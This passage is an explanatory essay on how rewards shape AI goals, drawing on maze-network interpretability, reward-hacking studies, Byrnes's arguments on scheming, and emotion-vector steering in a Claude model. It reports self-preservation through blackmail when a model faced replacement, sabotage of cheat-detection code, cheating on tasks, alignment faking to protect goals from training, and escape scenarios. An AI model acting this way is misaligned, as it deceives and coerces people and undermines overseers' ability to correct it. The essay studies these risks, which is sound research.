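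This reply shows how a strong value could lead an AI to preserve it, but it assumes that the value is already strong and active during reflection. Shard theory implies that rewards in mazes produce a value that is most active in mazes. A commenter proposed having the AI reflect during training and rewarding it for deciding in favor of diamonds. That might work, or it might just teach the AI which conclusion to report.

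### Evidence from trained networks

The first detailed evidence came from a small network that moves a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When researchers later put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the empty corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023) studied about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the mouse had to choose between the two. Always predicting that it would choose the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a statistical model that used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, was right 82.4%. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the team controlled for the length of the path.

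They also found that 11 of the 128 channels at one layer of the network tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. With activity from a maze where the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11%. Altering one of the layer's 32,768 values was often enough to send the mouse to a spot with no cheese, though this didn't work for some spots.

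This fits the idea of two learned goals whose strength depends on the situation, but a single rule that weighs distance against direction might produce similar behavior. The network was also far too simple to understand that it was receiving rewards, so its behavior is not evidence of what an agent with that knowledge would do.

Language models have that knowledge. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats earned full reward. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways no one had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave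 well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent.

The team then repeated the training with a prompt telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated just as readily, but its wider misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%. Since it was rewarded for the same cheats, the difference must lie in how it interpreted the cheating. This supports Turner and Pope's claim that reward strengthens the thinking behind an act as well as the act. It is weaker evidence for separate shards, because the model may have learned from human writing that cheaters tend to be dishonest in other ways and taken on that whole character.

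A more recent model, GLM-5.3, sometimes reasons about its own training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) draws on transcripts of routine tests at Apollo Research, a company that studies deception in AI. Without prompting, the model occasionally considered that if it behaved badly now, training might make that behavior more likely later. People who refuse a first dose of heroin reason similarly. The model seemed to believe that its developers wanted the goals it was protecting, but Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could lead a model to protect bad goals by behaving well until training ended.

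Their best guess is that this reasoning grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. If so, thoughts about reward came first and concern for the model's future character came later, the reverse of the order Turner assumed in 2022. Transcripts of a finished model cannot settle whether the guess is right. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could test it.

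Reasoning about training could also lead a model to hide what it believes. Suppose a model thinks that one answer is right but that its graders expect another. If it gives the answer it believes and they mark it down, training may weaken its habit of saying what it believes. To protect its honesty, it might therefore give the expected answer, even though it believes that answer is wrong. A designer who saw only the answer and the reward would notice nothing unusual.

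## Would emotion-like signals make an AI's goals more robust or harder to specify?

Human emotions are fairly simple and there are several of them, and an AI designer might want to copy both features. Sutskever's argument was about simplicity, which can make a drive useful in more situations. For example, a drive to avoid damage would help a robot both in a kitchen and on the Moon, where a rule about gas stoves would be useless. Having several drives may matter more for safety, because a classic worry about AI is that it will pursue one goal and sacrifice everything else.

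### Drives that satiate

An agent with several drives still has to choose what to do next. Byrnes points out that a brain deciding between the couch and the gym must weigh the two somehow, and he knows of no sensible alternative to combining its drives into a single reward. How the drives combine makes a large difference.

Suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between two drives, with a hours for one and b for the other. If the reward is 1.1a + b, an hour spent on a always earns more than an hour spent on b, so the agent puts all 10 hours into a. Now suppose that each drive satiates, so that every extra hour adds less than the one before:

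R = 1.1 log a + log b

With natural logarithms, extra time adds reward at a rate of 1.1/a for one drive and 1/b for the other. The agent does best when these rates are equal, so a = 1.1b, which gives about 5.2 hours for the first drive and 4.8 hours for the second.

This version also tolerates mistakes better. If the designer had written 0.9 instead of 1.1, the agent with the simple sum would have moved all 10 hours to b. The agent with logarithms would have changed its split only slightly, to about 4.7 and 5.3 hours.

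But drives can be balanced without being good. If b were time spent on cruelty, the agent would spend 4.8 hours a day being cruel. Power would also still serve both drives, because logarithms keep growing, though slowly. An agent that obtained 1,000 hours of work by copying itself would raise its reward from about 3.4 to 13.1. Even if a designer capped each drive so that nothing beyond five hours counted, the agent could gain by making sure that nobody ever interrupted those hours, much as people with plenty to eat still save for old age.

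### Punishing lies and punishing getting caught

Choosing the drives is harder than balancing them, and small errors can have large effects. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes notes that reversing the sign of the reward turns a program that excels at winning a board game into one that excels at losing it. He also points out that a penalty for lying, which sounds wise, is in practice the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds terrible, because the penalty arrives only if someone detects the lie.

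Suppose a successful lie earns an AI 1 point, a detected lie costs it 10, and honesty earns nothing. If the chance of detection is p, a lie earns on average:

(1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p

Lying therefore increases the expected score whenever the chance of detection is below 1/11, or about 9%. Raising the penalty to 100 points lowers that threshold to about 1%, but an undetectable lie still increases the score however large the penalty is.

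Byrnes calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on the agent's outward actions and their results, and not on what the agent is thinking. He argues that almost every reward function in AI research is behaviorist, and that such functions will eventually produce AIs that scheme, meaning that they act cooperative while looking for chances to do serious harm. He compares such an AI to a prisoner whom the guards have caught and punished for several escape attempts. The punishments taught the prisoner when escape would fail, but he still wants to leave, so he will walk out if a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open.

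Much depends on what the AI does during training. An AI that never tries a lie it could get away with is never rewarded for lying, and shard theory would predict that its habit of honesty grows stronger. The reward-hacking study also suggests that rewards alone do not determine what a model learns. But an AI that plans, which is the kind Byrnes is mainly concerned with, can work out that a lie would succeed without ever having told one.

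### Rewarding thoughts

Byrnes's alternative is a reward that responds to the agent's thoughts, as he believes human compassion and pride do. For example, someone whose friends admire baggy jeans can enjoy wearing them alone by imagining the friends' reaction. Byrnes guesses that some people give themselves a small reward of this kind 10,000 times a day. A person who takes pride in being honest has a reason to tell the truth even when nobody could discover a lie. But whether pride encourages good behavior depends on whose admiration the person wants. In Byrnes's example, the person in baggy jeans also enjoys mocking a stranger in skinny jeans.

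For an AI, engineers would need a tool that detects concepts in the network's internal activity and passes the result to the reward function. Some agents already receive rewards based on their internal states, such as a curiosity reward for encountering things they failed to predict, but that reward doesn't make them more honest.

Nobody has written the code for a reward function that detects deception among the concepts a network has learned for itself. Even if someone did, an AI that lost reward for thoughts flagged as deceptive might learn to deceive in ways the function missed. Byrnes says he has lines of research worth pursuing but no technical plan that he expects to work.

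### Shaping desires too much or too little

Designers must also decide how closely an AI's desires should follow its rewards. As training continues, the value function becomes a better estimate of reward, including any reward that comes from the designer's mistakes. If human approval earns reward, a capable agent might discover that it can force people to approve by kidnapping their families. This is specification gaming, and it becomes more likely as rewards further shape the agent's desires.

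The designer could stop shaping the agent's desires before the agent finds such loopholes. But the agent would then act on desires that matched the reward in training and might conflict with it in new situations, a problem called goal misgeneralization. Its desires would also depend heavily on which experiences happened to come first.

Byrnes considers stopping all updates too crude and is more interested in pausing some updates in some situations, as he thinks the brain does for compassion. But the rest of the network would keep learning, and if it came to represent people differently, a paused detector might no longer respond to them. Engineers could let the detector retrain itself whenever it was more than 95% confident. Byrnes thinks this might keep it on target but might also lead it to respond to meaningless patterns, since no independent signal would correct it.

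The strength of each drive matters too. Byrnes believes nearly all human drives cause serious psychological problems at either extreme. He would not know how to find the healthy middle without trial and error, which is dangerous with a powerful AI. Developers could test the AI in a simulation first, but the real world would be different. An AI that seemed compassionate in the simulation might turn out to care about other AIs and not about people. Automated search would help only if some of the reward functions it searched were good.

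### Which drives would developers choose?

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes divides the drives that a brain-like AI could have into three categories:

- **Drives needed for general intelligence.** Curiosity is probably one, and an urge to pay attention to human language may be another.
- **Other human drives.** These include hunger, disgust and the social instincts behind guilt, loyalty and sympathy.
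- **Drives unlike those of any animal.** A company might reward its AI for increasing a bank balance, for example.

He expects developers to combine the drives needed for intelligence with newly invented ones, which are easy to write and work well at first. An AI with a drive to increase a bank balance might earn money in ordinary ways until it could hack the bank. The AI would lack social instincts by default, because nobody knows exactly how the brain produces them and developers would not need them to build a capable AI.

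Byrnes's main evidence that intelligence does not require social instincts is high-functioning sociopaths. He has known a couple of them well, and they understood science, language and themselves, and carried out elaborate plans. He says such people can correctly answer questions about what is honorable, but the answers do not motivate them. A couple of acquaintances are weak evidence, though Byrnes also mentions a patient, SM, who has no amygdala and largely lacks negative social emotions but still has general intelligence.

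These cases make it plausible that an intelligent agent could lack concern for others, but they don't show that AI will, because that depends on how developers build it. An AI that learns from human writing starts out very differently from Byrnes's brain-like design.

### The argument for ruthless superintelligence

Byrnes developed this into a broader prediction in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). Unless someone invents new safety techniques, he expects artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI far more capable than people, to lie, cheat and steal whenever it is useful, and to be indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies.

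Byrnes observes that an AI able to run a company for years or create a new science cannot be choosing its actions at random. He thinks it could find actions that work in only two ways, by imitating skilled people or by searching for actions that bring about the future it wants, which he calls consequentialism. An AI that imitates people tends to copy their decency along with their skill, and Byrnes thinks this is why current language models are not ruthless. A search for the best-scoring action lacks that restraint, so if the goal is to make a person happy, it might select drugging them.

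Byrnes then argues that imitation cannot lead to superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asks whether they could match humanity, which invented language, science and industry without outside help. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes thinks that decision would have to depend on whether the ideas helped achieve goals. As the models learned more, the influence of the original human writing would shrink toward nothing. He concludes that superintelligence will rely on consequentialism whether it comes from language models or another kind of AI.

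Readers questioned whether imitation and consequentialism were the only possibilities. One noted that people learn from surprising observations, which is neither imitation nor the ruthless pursuit of a goal. Another objected that reinforcement learning is a growing part of language models' training, so Byrnes should be less sure that their abilities come almost entirely from imitation. But if the second reader is right, language models are already moving toward the methods that worry Byrnes.

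A more hopeful reader proposed that developers continue character training, which teaches a model traits such as honesty, throughout the AI's later learning. This reader thought the result was more than 50% likely to be "nice AIs", but was less confident about superintelligence. The proposal addresses Byrnes's worry that later learning would dilute the original training. If P is the amount of original training and N the amount of later learning, the original share is P/(P + N), which approaches 0 as N grows. If a fraction c of the later learning is character training, the combined share of original and character training is (P + cN)/(P + N), which approaches c. With c = 0.1, at least a tenth of the training would always support good character.

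However, a share of training does not guarantee influence over the AI's decisions. Something must also grade the character training, and if the grader judges only behavior, the AI could again learn to avoid getting caught. The reply therefore weakens the claim that human influence must disappear, but does not show that the remaining influence would be enough.

Even if Byrnes is right that AI will lack human instincts by default, a safe AI may not need them. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. That is a lower standard than having values we would want to shape the whole future, but it is still demanding because developers cannot fully rehearse some of those situations, such as an AI's first real opportunity to escape their control.

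### How language models differ from brains

A genome cannot refer to honesty, which is why Byrnes needs an elaborate theory of social instincts. Language models learn human concepts from text, so a developer can name honesty as a requirement in a written specification and have another model judge whether an answer complies. A commenter on Byrnes's essay about reward functions described language model training this way and gave as an example Anthropic's constitution, a document about how its models should behave.

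*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* argues that successors to GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, could judge outcomes well enough to provide an adequate "human value function", though this would not make an AI care about those judgments. Byrnes sees the same gap between judging and caring in sociopaths who can answer questions about ethics. A judge that understands honesty can still miss a well-hidden lie, so specifying a goal clearly does not remove the problem with behaviorist rewards.

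Other differences make AI more dangerous than the comparison with people suggests. A person's reward circuits are hard to reach, while an AI with access to its own code might edit its rewards or values. People who cheat usually live among others strong enough to punish them, but a superintelligent AI might have no equals to restrain it. Copying could also spread one flaw to millions of systems.

But copying helps safety researchers. They can put the same model in the same tempting situation hundreds of times and change one thing inside it, which they could never do with a person.

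### Emotion concepts in a Claude model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result is an emotion vector, a pattern of activity associated with that emotion. They could then steer the model by adding a vector to its activity or subtracting one from it.

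In one test, the model played an email assistant that learned the company was about to replace it and the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it used blackmail 22% of the time. Steering toward "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and steering toward "calm" lowered it to 0%. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) notes that the test used an early, unreleased version of the model and that the released version rarely behaves this way.

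The team also gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. It cheated about 5% of the time under strong steering away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time under strong steering toward it. In some cases, its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical even as the steering made it more likely to cheat.

These emotion concepts apply widely, as Sutskever's argument would suggest, but here that made the model's good behavior less robust, because the same vector increased both blackmail and cheating. Making the model calmer is not a complete remedy. Steering toward "calm", "happy" or "loving" made it more likely to go along with users' false beliefs, while steering away from these emotions made it harsher.

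The vectors act like a value function in at most a limited way. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities, it tended to prefer those that activated positive emotions. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's Elo score by an average of 212 points. By the usual Elo formula, if the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, that increase would make it choose the higher-scored one about 77% of the time.

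But nobody has shown that the emotion vectors estimate future reward. They mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next words, even if it belongs to the user or a fictional character. Steering the model toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so a single scale from good to bad cannot explain the results. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) also finds little evidence that the vectors motivate a model to seek more of some things and less of others, as valence does in people.

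Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) describe a closer match in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They trained a small network to predict, from a language model's internal activity, whether the model would answer a problem correctly, and it needed less than 1% of the neurons in a layer. When they switched off the most important 1% of neurons in one layer at a time, accuracy on math problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers tested. Switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6%. They call these experiments preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activity for other reasons.

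Predicting success does not require anything like emotion. Williams gives the example of a chess player who follows how a game is going without feeling much pleasure or displeasure. He also discusses an experiment in which Han and colleagues trained a small language model to find rewards in a maze, then identified a direction in its internal activity that tracked how well it was doing at its goals. That direction had a similarity of only 0.12 to the main positive-to-negative direction among emotion vectors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.
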